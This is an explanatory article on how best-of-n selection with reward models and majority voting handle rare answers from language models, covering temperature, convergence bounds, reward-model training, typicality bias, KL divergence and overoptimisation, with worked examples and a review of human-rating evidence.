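# How best-of-n selection with reward models, and majority voting, treat rare answers

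## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Developers make use of this by drawing many answers to a question and keeping one. *Best-of-n* returns the answer that scores highest according to a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers. *Majority voting* returns the answer that appears most often. Both methods can discard a correct or original answer that the model seldom produces.

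Many high-performing model variants rely heavily on drawing several candidates and then selecting among them, according to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from programming, the AlphaCode system, which generated a very large number of programs, filtered and clustered them by how they behaved, and submitted a handful. Choosing is easy when software can check an answer, for instance by running tests on a program. Otherwise, choosing is the hard part, and *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "selection bottleneck".

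### One question, eight samples

How many times do the hour and minute hands of a clock meet in a day, if midnight counts once? The correct answer is 22, because the hands meet only eleven times in every twelve hours. A tempting wrong answer is 24, or once an hour. Someone who knows about the eleven meetings but counts midnight at both ends of the day gets 23.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Five samples give 24, two give 23, and one gives the correct answer, 22. Picking one of the eight at random would return 22 one time in eight. Majority voting returns 24. Best-of-n returns 22 only if the reward model scores that sample higher than each of the other seven.

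### Sampling, temperature and coverage

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws one token, appends it and repeats. *Temperature*, written T, is a setting that makes those probabilities more or less even. The program divides each logit by T before it applies the softmax, in the form that *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives:

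probability of a token = exp(logit / T) ÷ (sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens)

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The least likely token drops below 2% at T = 0.5 and rises to nearly 19% at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the top token (greedy decoding), so every sample is the same.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely text of every kind more common. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes an "unreliable tail" of very improbable tokens, any of which can spoil a text if sampled. It also describes two common remedies, top-k and top-p sampling, which cut off the tail. Either remedy can also remove a rare correct answer before selection begins.

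Orly and colleagues measured how temperature changes the chance of a correct answer. They tested four fairly small open models on programming, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question showed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate could only fall as the temperature rose. When it was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a peak at some positive temperature and then declined. Only sampling can solve questions with this second pattern, but on many of them a slight amount of randomness gave a fairly high success rate, so the correct answer is not always rare.

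If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then n samples contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.1 and fifty samples, for which this probability is 99.5%. If 22 has a probability of one in eight on the clock puzzle, eight samples will include it about 66% of the time. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. High coverage does not guarantee a correct final answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that the correct answer was among the samples in 43% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong.

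### Best-of-n, step by step

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides best-of-n into a generation phase and a selection phase. In the generation phase, the model produces n independent answers to one prompt. In the selection phase, a reward model gives each answer a score based on the prompt and the answer, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The generating model needs no further training.

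Best-of-n selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct sample scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one, regardless of the average score of each group. The table shows this for the clock puzzle with two imaginary reward models, A and B.

| Final answer | Samples | Highest score from A | Highest score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 23 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 22 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

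Best-of-8 returns 22 with A but 24 with B, where one of the five samples that end in 24 happens to score very well. The rule doesn't use frequency, but a common answer still has more chances at a high score. If the scores were pure noise, best-of-8 would return 24 five times in eight.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a typical research set-up. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight answers to each of a thousand prompts at temperature 0.8, a reward model picked one answer per prompt, and two other reward models graded the picks. Grading this way takes little effort, but if all the reward models underrate the same unusual answer, rejecting it counts as a good choice.

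### Majority voting, step by step

Majority voting, also called self-consistency or plurality voting, needs no second model. The program draws n samples and extracts the final answer from each, ignoring the reasoning. It then groups answers that mean the same thing and returns the answer from the largest group. Ma and Zhang drew 16 samples per question and did not count responses without a usable final answer.

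Voting requires a way to group equivalent answers, which Niu and colleagues call an "answer-equivalence rule". Such a rule would count "22", "twenty-two" and "11 × 2" as the same answer. This is easy for numbers, but there may be no sensible rule for essays or stories, so voting is mostly suited to mathematics, multiple-choice questions and similar tasks.

Despite its name, majority voting does not require a majority. Three votes out of eight are enough if no other answer gets more than two. A correct answer that most samples miss can therefore win if their mistakes differ. It loses when too many samples make the same mistake, as on the clock puzzle, where many wrongly answer 24. Drawing more samples does not help in that case because, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws*, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. They also tested weighted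 majority voting, a hybrid in which each sample's vote counts in proportion to its reward-model score.

### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into the score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". These marks usually come from human annotators, a carefully instructed language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

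The link between marks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, though not always. If r is the score, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

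loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. When it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 1.9 has no meaning by itself and does not show that an answer is correct. The textbook points out that even the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect, only better than the other one. The loss is also computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so the score for an answer unlike any of them is an extrapolation and could be too low or too high.

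For mathematics and programming, developers can train reward models on correctness instead of preference. An *outcome reward model* learns from whole solutions labeled correct or incorrect by their final answers. At every token, it predicts the probability that the solution will end correctly, and the program combines these predictions into one score. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps, which cost more to collect but can show where an error occurs. Best-of-n must then combine the step scores into one, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a version that returns the solution whose lowest step score is highest. Under that rule, one low score is enough to reject a solution, even if every step is valid and the reward model has scored one of them wrongly.

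### What "rare" can mean

Writers on this subject use "rare" for at least three different properties, and an answer can have one without the others.

One sense of "rare" is that the generating model seldom gives the answer on this prompt. This probability decides a vote, and it is what "rare answer" means here unless stated otherwise. It can change with the way the model is sampled. In an example from Ma and Zhang, the vote over a model's sampled solutions to a question from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came out as 9. Whichever answer is correct, few of those solutions gave 83, but seven of the eight programs that the same model wrote to solve the question returned it.

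An answer unlike the examples the reward model was trained on is better described as unfamiliar than rare. The clock answer 22 may be rare for a weak generator but familiar to a reward model whose training pairs included a textbook solution. Common answers can also be unfamiliar. Different models write in different ways, so a new generator's most ordinary answer may be unlike anything in an older reward model's data.

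The remaining property is unusual wording of a common answer. "The hands coincide on two dozen occasions" is an odd way to state the example's most frequent answer, 24. A vote with a good equivalence rule counts it with the other 24s. A reward model scores the whole text, so the wording can affect the score even when the answer is the same. A very unusual derivation of a common answer can have the same effect.

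Experiments often measure only one of these. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the correct samples are a minority, which measures probability under the generator but not familiarity to the reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, and found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. This is evidence about how common a word is in general, and it does not show how reward models score a full-length correct solution that a generator produces once in a hundred tries.

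### Why rare answers matter, and why most rules distrust them

On an easy question, the correct answer is usually also the most common one, so any reasonable rule will return it. Rare answers matter on hard questions, where a model may find the solution in only a few of many samples while the rest make the same mistake. They also matter in open-ended work, because any original ideas will tend to be among those that appear only once or twice. If sixty out of a hundred story ideas from one model share a premise, that premise is not original for that model, however well it reads.

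But most unusual answers are wrong. Orly and colleagues write that higher temperatures improve the chance of a novel solution but also produce more errors, inconsistencies and nonsense. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about programs, where a high temperature explores more solutions but also yields more that are completely wrong. On the clock puzzle, 23 is rarer than 24 but no more correct. A rule that favoured the least common answer would have picked 22 in this batch of eight, but in the next batch it might just as easily have picked a lone sample that ended in 25.

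## The mathematics of selection and rare answers

A rare answer's chance of being selected depends on how probable each answer is and, for best-of-n, on how the reward model scores each one. Suppose the model's true probabilities on the clock puzzle match the batch of eight, so a sample ends in 24 with probability 5/8, in 23 with probability 2/8, and in 22, the correct answer, with probability 1/8, or 12.5%. A majority vote over eight samples, with ties broken at random, is correct 2.2% of the time, and a vote over a hundred samples is correct less than once in 250,000 attempts. Best-of-n with a reward model that always scores 22 highest is correct 66% of the time with eight samples and almost 100% with a hundred.

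### Why voting returns the mode

The mode is the model's most probable answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. If the samples are independent and no other answer ties with the mode, the chance that majority voting returns the mode approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

To prove this, let Δ be the gap in probability between the mode and the runner-up, and compare the mode with any one rival. Each sample adds 1 to the mode's lead if it ends in the mode, subtracts 1 if it ends in the rival, and otherwise leaves the lead alone. On average a sample adds at least Δ, so after n samples the expected lead is at least nΔ. The rival can draw level only if the actual lead falls short of its expected value by nΔ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its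 expected value, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than exp(−nΔ²/2). With M possible answers there are M − 1 rivals, so

P(the vote does not return the mode) ≤ (M − 1) · exp(−nΔ²/2)

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives this bound for the case in which the mode is the correct answer. The proof doesn't assume that the mode is correct, so the bound also holds when it is wrong. A correct answer that is less probable than some wrong one therefore becomes increasingly likely to lose the vote as the number of samples grows, even if it appears in every batch. On the clock puzzle, the gap between 24 and 22 is 1/2, so the chance that 22 catches up is at most exp(−n/8). The figure for a hundred samples comes from this bound.

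Other proofs reach the same limit. Wu and colleagues also compare the mode's count with those of its rivals, and they assume a maximum answer length so that the number of possible answers is finite. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the law of large numbers and includes the borderline case where a correct and a wrong answer are equally probable and each wins the vote half the time.

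For a finite number of samples the exact probability takes more work. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses the multinomial formula, which gives the probability of any particular set of vote counts. For three answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and counts y₁, y₂ and y₃, it is

n! / (y₁! y₂! y₃!) · p₁^y₁ · p₂^y₂ · p₃^y₃

Summing this over every set of counts in which the correct answer comes first, and counting a tie between two answers as half a win, gives the 2.2% for eight samples. The Hoeffding bound is 37% in this case, so it is a poor estimate for small batches.

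Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe a consequence they call anti-scaling. When a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong but it can still produce the correct one, drawing more samples raises coverage towards 100% while the accuracy of voting falls towards zero. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the most likely answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. In real sampling logs, they found that voting accuracy levelled off well below coverage.

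With only two possible answers, an answer is the mode if its probability is above one half. *Odds Law* connects this case to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large jury is almost sure to be right if each member is right more than half the time, and almost sure to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the limit of voting accuracy jumps at one half. With unlimited voting, a question the model gets right 51% of the time is always answered correctly, and one it gets right 49% of the time is always answered incorrectly.

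When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a majority vote with a probability well below 50%. For example, as the number of samples grows, a correct answer with a probability of 20% wins if eight wrong answers have 10% each, but loses if a single wrong answer has 21%.

### How many samples each rule needs

Voting settles slowly when the two leading answers are close. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, worked out how many samples each rule needs to return the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. According to their theorems, these numbers are enough (logarithms are natural here and below):

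majority voting: n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / Δ²

best-of-n: n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / Δ

For a 95% chance of success with a gap Δ of 0.1, voting needs about 600 samples and best-of-n about 60. With a gap of 0.01, voting needs about 60,000 and best-of-n about 600. Huang and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds. On some problems, voting keeps a fixed chance of failing if it uses fewer than 1/Δ² samples, as does best-of-n with fewer than 1/Δ.

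In a majority vote, the mode's lead grows as nΔ, while random fluctuations in that lead grow as √n. The lead exceeds the fluctuations only when n is larger than 1/Δ². Best-of-n, by contrast, needs only one correct sample, and each sample is correct with probability at least Δ.

Both theorems assume that the correct answer is the most likely one. The best-of-n theorem also needs a reward that is highest at the correct answer and nowhere else. Huang and colleagues derive the second assumption from the first, because when the correct answer is the most likely, the model's own probability is such a reward. When the correct answer is rare, a reward that followed probability would be highest at a wrong answer, and best-of-n would find that wrong answer faster than a vote would.

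If the reward model does rank a rare correct answer highest, best-of-n needs about log(1/δ)/p samples to select it with probability 1 − δ, where p is the answer's probability. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 samples for a 95% chance. Voting cannot reach that chance with any number of samples if a wrong answer is more probable. The formula with p is also more useful when the correct answer is common but only slightly more probable than a wrong one. If their probabilities are 30% and 29%, the theorem requires 600 samples because the gap is only 0.01, yet nine samples contain the correct answer 96% of the time.

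Bay and Yearick offer a simpler rule of thumb, which is that a vote settles after roughly as many samples as the "effective number of answers". They calculate this number by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. For the clock puzzle, it is about 2.1. The rule is reasonable when one answer leads clearly, but it can mislead when two are close. Two answers at 51% and 49% have an effective number of 2, but the vote between them takes thousands of samples to become reliable.

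### What best-of-n does with frequency

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for best-of-n, on the assumption that no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

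The first term is the probability that none of the n samples scores higher than y. The second subtracts the probability that every sample scores below y, since those batches don't contain y.

For the top-scored answer, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the batch contains the answer. If the top-scored answer has a probability of 1%, best-of-n returns it 63% of the time with 100 samples and more than 99% of the time with 500. With enough samples, best-of-n returns the top-scored answer however rare it is. But if half of all samples score higher than an answer with the same 1% probability, the chance that best-of-n returns it with 100 samples is less than one in 10³⁰.

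Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the same result with frequency and score separated. They treat scores as continuous, a fair approximation when there are very many possible answers. If Q is the share of samples that score below y, best-of-n multiplies y's original probability by n · Qⁿ⁻¹. With 100 samples, an answer that beats 99% of the others becomes about 37 times as probable as before. Two answers of the same rank get the same multiplier, even if one is a thousand times rarer. Rarity makes an answer less likely to appear in the batch, but does not otherwise reduce its chance of being selected unless it lowers the score.

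These formulas depend only on the ranking of the scores. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as doubling every score or adding 10 to all of them, leaves the results unchanged.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that more varied sampling helps best-of-n whenever it makes the correct answer more likely, but helps majority voting only if the correct answer overtakes every rival. Suppose a change of prompt raises the correct answer from 5% to 10% of samples and lowers the leading wrong answer from 60% to 50%. The chance that ten samples include the correct answer rises from 40% to 65%, but a majority vote over many samples would still pick the leading wrong answer. This comparison assumes that the best-of-n scorer recognises the correct answer. Bay and Yearick place real reward models somewhere between a perfect scorer, with which best-of-n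 reaches coverage, and a scorer that follows frequency, with which it drops to the modal ceiling.

### Typicality bias as a tie-breaker

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a simple model of a score that partly follows frequency. They write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

score(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + α · log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here p is the probability of the answer under a base model, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from human ratings to be positive. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to every answer in a batch and cannot affect which one is chosen.

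Now suppose that several answers are equally good, so their scores differ only in α · log p. For any positive α, this term rises with p, so the most probable one in the batch has the highest score. Best-of-n picks the highest score however small the gap, so it chooses the same answer whether α is 0.001 or 1.

Suppose the generator and the base model both assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three equally good answers. With three samples, voting returns the rarest answer if it appears at least twice, which happens 2.8% of the time, or if all three answers appear once and it wins the random tie-break. The three-way tie has a probability of 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 10.8%, and the rarest answer wins a third of those ties, which adds 3.6% for a total of 6.4%. Best-of-3 with typicality bias returns the rarest answer only if all three samples are that answer, which has a probability of 0.1³,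 or 0.1%.

| Rule | Answer with probability 0.6 | Answer with probability 0.3 | Answer with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Voting, n = 3 | 68.4% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Best-of-3 with typicality bias | 93.6% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Voting, n = 8 | 81.1% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Best-of-8 with typicality bias | 99.93% | 0.07% | 0.000001% |

With eight samples, the rarest answer is in the batch 57% of the time, but best-of-8 returns it only once in 100 million batches. The bias makes best-of-n less likely than voting to return a rare answer. A rare answer can win a vote if it happens to appear more often than any other answer, whereas under best-of-n a single copy of a more common answer is enough to beat it.

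Zhang and colleagues developed the formula to explain what happens in training, where the size of α does matter. Training on preferences usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. They show that, among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the power is 1.1 and the rarest of the three answers falls only from 10% to 8.7%, whereas best-of-8 with the same α nearly eliminates it.

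The result for best-of-n holds only if the answers are equally good and nothing else in the score separates them. If their quality differs, the size of α matters. To be selected, the answer with probability 0.1 has to be better than the one with 0.6 by more than α · log 6, which is 0.9 points when α is 0.5 but only 0.018 points when α is 0.01. Random variation in the scores also weakens the effect of a small α. If each sample's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, a disadvantage of 0.018 points has little effect. Even with 1,000 samples, each copy of the rare answer is only about 6% less likely to get the highest score than a copy of the common one. Real reward models' scores depend on length, wording and much else, so a very small α would have only a slight influence on which answer is selected.

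The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which drops with every extra token, so a long answer would score badly for its length alone. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, which does not have this built-in preference for short answers. The two measures can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. Length does not matter in the example above because the answers have fixed probabilities.

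### A small KL divergence can hide the loss

Researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved a model from its original behaviour. They divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average the results using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities.

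In the example with three answers, best-of-8 gives a divergence of only about 0.51 nats, although two of the answers have practically vanished. Nearly all of this comes from the most common answer, whose probability rose from 60% to almost 100%, and log(1/0.6) is 0.51. The divergence is an average weighted by the probabilities after selection, so the two answers that nearly vanished contribute almost nothing. More samples barely change the figure, because it cannot exceed log(1/0.6) however rare those two answers become.

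The reverse divergence compares the old probabilities with the new ones and averages using the old ones as weights, so lost answers count at their full original probability. It is about 3.1 nats at n = 8 and keeps growing with n. A low value of the usual measure therefore doesn't guarantee that rare answers are still available.

Many papers calculate the usual divergence for best-of-n with the formula

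log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.20 nats for eight samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had claimed, an equality. Their own example has two equally probable answers, one scoring higher than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Gui and colleagues note that the formula is nearly exact when every single response has a very low probability, as with long free-form text. It is least accurate when there are a few likely answers, which is common in mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

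Gui and colleagues also argue for best-of-n based on its *win rate*, which is how often the selected answer scores at least as well as a single ordinary sample. For any given KL divergence, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate any method could achieve. This is a strong result if the score reflects what users want. But the win rate and the usual KL divergence both give little weight to answers that have disappeared, so a method can do very well on both and still return one answer nearly every time.

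### How rare wrong answers win

The score can also favor rare answers, unlike in the cases so far. Reward models make larger errors, in either direction, on unfamiliar text, and rare answers are often unfamiliar. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, so it can select a rare answer whose score is too high by mistake.

A second illustration shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a common correct answer scores 1. The batch also contains some rare wrong answers, whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, then, a rare answer scores 2 points lower than the common one. The chance that one such answer scores above 1 is 2.3%. With m of them, the chance that at least one does is

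1 − (1 − 0.023)ᵐ

which is 21% for ten rare wrong answers and 90% for a hundred. A reward model can thus penalise rare answers on average and still, in a large enough batch, usually pick one.

The spread of the scores matters as much as their average. If the rare answers score −2 on average with a standard deviation of 2, the typical penalty is larger than before, but one of ten beats the common answer 50% of the time. An experiment that reports only the average score of rare answers cannot show how often one of them will win.

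Both worked examples use invented numbers, and the result of the second depends heavily on the scoring errors being independent. If all the rare answers shared a single error, a hundred of them would win no more often than one, 2.3% of the time. Real errors are probably partly correlated. For example, a reward model may give high scores to wrong answers written in the same style for the same reason, so they would count as fewer independent attempts.

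Overoptimisation occurs when a higher n leads to worse answers by the true standard. A small extension of the example shows that this can happen without any change in the reward model or the generator. In it, 90% of samples give the common correct answer, and each of the others gives a different wrong answer with a score drawn as before.

| Samples | Best-of-n returns the correct answer |
|---|---|
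| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.3% |

Best-of-n selection improves accuracy at first, because the correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. As the number of samples grows, accuracy eventually falls, because each new wrong answer is another chance for the reward model to score one far too high, while further copies of the correct answer don't raise its score. The wrong answers here are all different, so a majority vote over 100 samples is almost certain to be correct.

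*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this damage can grow with the square root of the number of samples. The proof constructs a worst case around a single answer whose probability is at least 3/n. That is rare enough to have little effect on the reward model's average error, but the answer still appears in more than 95% of batches of n samples. If the average squared error over the generator's samples is 0.01, an answer that makes up 1% of samples can have an error of 1 point, and one that makes up 0.01% can have an error of 10 points. In the worst case, best-of-n's choice falls short of an ideal choice in quality by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, where ε is the square root of the average squared error. A reward model with an excellent average on ordinary samples could therefore still fail badly under heavy selection, though the bound does not establish how common such failures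 are.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a simpler system that they could solve mathematically. In it, a statistical model predicts a number, the program draws k predictions, and a reward favours those close to a target value, which may differ from the truth. When the target is near the truth, more samples always reduce the error. If the target is exactly right, the error of best-of-k shrinks in proportion to 1/k². But when the target is far from the truth, raising k beyond some best value increases the error. With a very large k, some prediction lands almost exactly on the target, so the selected prediction is about as far from the truth as the target is.

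They also let the program choose at random, with better odds for higher-scored predictions. As the choice favors high scores more strongly and approaches best-of-k, the range of rewards for which more samples always help gets narrower. To check the theory, they had two small language models answer school mathematics questions and used other models as judges. They found a best number of samples there too.

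A rare correct answer can lose to a common wrong answer or to rare wrong ones. Suppose the common answer, which scores 1, is wrong, and the batch also contains one rare correct answer and a hundred rare wrong ones, all with scores from the distribution above. Best-of-n returns the common wrong answer about 10% of the time, one of the rare wrong answers about 89% of the time, and the correct answer 0.9% of the time.

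## Evidence that human raters prefer typical text

Reward models learn from people's judgments, so a typicality bias in their scores could start with the raters. The main evidence for this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who model an answer's score as its true quality plus α · log p, where p is the probability a base model gives the answer. They estimated α from human ratings and got 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, both clearly above zero. But it is unclear from these data whether raters like typical text for its own sake or because typical answers tend to be clearer and better.

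### The ratings behind the estimate

The ratings come from *HelpSteer*, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at Nvidia. They gathered 10,459 prompts, many of which asked for a summary, a rewrite, a classification or an answer drawn from a supplied text. One Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 raters in the United States, who had all taken a training course and a test, scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

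The raters scored each answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues later paired answers to the same prompt. Their main analysis uses 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and it counts the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner. This kind of regression can't use pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the estimate describes only pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed.

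### The regression and its result

Two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, supplied the measure of typicality, which is the average log-probability per token of each answer. Let d be the first answer's average minus the second's. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models:

P(first answer rated more helpful) = σ(α · d)

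If α were zero, the probability would be 50% for any d. As a check, they also used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.569 | 0.073 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.649 | 0.072 | 1.47 |
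| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.456 | 0.048 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.489 | 0.048 | 1.83 |

For the pairs with equal correctness, the standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.43 to 0.71 with Llama and 0.51 to 0.79 with GLM. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁴, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The effect is moderate. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other (about 0.6 nats per token) wins 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning, but that covers two standard deviations, from one below average to one above. The technology news site The Decoder reported that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer, which greatly overstates what the regression found.

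In the larger set of pairs, α is smaller but the odds ratio is higher, which requires d to vary about twice as much there, with a standard deviation near 1.3 nats per token. So answers that differ in correctness also seem to differ more in typicality, possibly because wrong answers are often atypical. If so, typicality carries some information about quality.

### What equal correctness leaves out

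Matching on correctness removes one large difference in quality but leaves others. HelpSteer includes ratings for coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as consistency and clarity of expression. These ratings have a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues did not match on coherence or adjust for it. A clear answer may be both easier for a base model to predict and more useful to a reader.

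Wang and colleagues use a base model's perplexity to measure coherence when they evaluate their own trained models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so it ranks answers in the reverse order of the average log-probability that Zhang and colleagues use for typicality. Wang and colleagues therefore treat typicality as a sign of good writing, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a source of bias. Perplexity does detect bad writing. When Wang and colleagues tested it on legal texts and Reddit posts, perplexity under Llama 2 13B distinguished original texts from shuffled ones more than 98% of the time.

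Clarity alone could produce this result. Suppose raters have no preference for typical text, but an answer that is one point clearer than its rival on the five-level scale wins 73% of the time, an effect of 1 on the log-odds scale. If answers that are more typical by 1 nat per token are also 0.57 points clearer on average, the regression will give an α of roughly 0.57. Answers 0.6 nats per token apart would then need to differ in clarity by only about a third of a point. These numbers are invented, but the coherence ratings could be used to check them.

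Length may also play a part. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several findings that people's preferences partly follow length, and notes that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. In HelpSteer, verbosity has a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. Longer answers can also look more typical per token, because the opening words of a text are hard to predict and make up a smaller share of a long one. When Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) scored stories without the prompts in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the one-word story "Silence" came out at 6.2 nats per token, about three times the usual figure for their base models' stories. Including the prompt, as the formula of Zhang and colleagues does, should reduce this effect.

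Two answers with the same correctness rating may still differ in correctness, because the scale has only five levels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked raters to compare answers directly, and they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. If correctness ratings are as coarse, some of the matched pairs still contain one answer that is more correct than the other.

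The estimate could also be too low. If familiar wording makes a claim seem truer, it will raise the correctness rating as well as the helpfulness rating. Matching on correctness would then remove part of the bias that the regression is supposed to measure. An estimate of α without this matching would at least show how much the matching changes the result, but the published results do not include one.

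### Other datasets and later work

Zhang and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the test on four more datasets. They took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood. Across five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, this happened in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison doesn't adjust for quality, so better answers could account for all of the excess. Two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and a set of summaries from OpenAI, have human ratings, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and the Skywork dataset mixes sources.

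Larger base models generally showed a stronger effect. This is consistent with people preferring typical text and larger models measuring how typical text is more accurately, but it is equally consistent with larger models being better at predicting good answers.

Zhang and colleagues say they could not repeat the full regression because most of these datasets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024) has both, and it would give a stricter test than the original data. Its answers are more coherent, and their verbosity barely correlates with helpfulness (0.06). Correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness, compared with 73% in HelpSteer, so less of the variance could reflect a separate preference for typical text.

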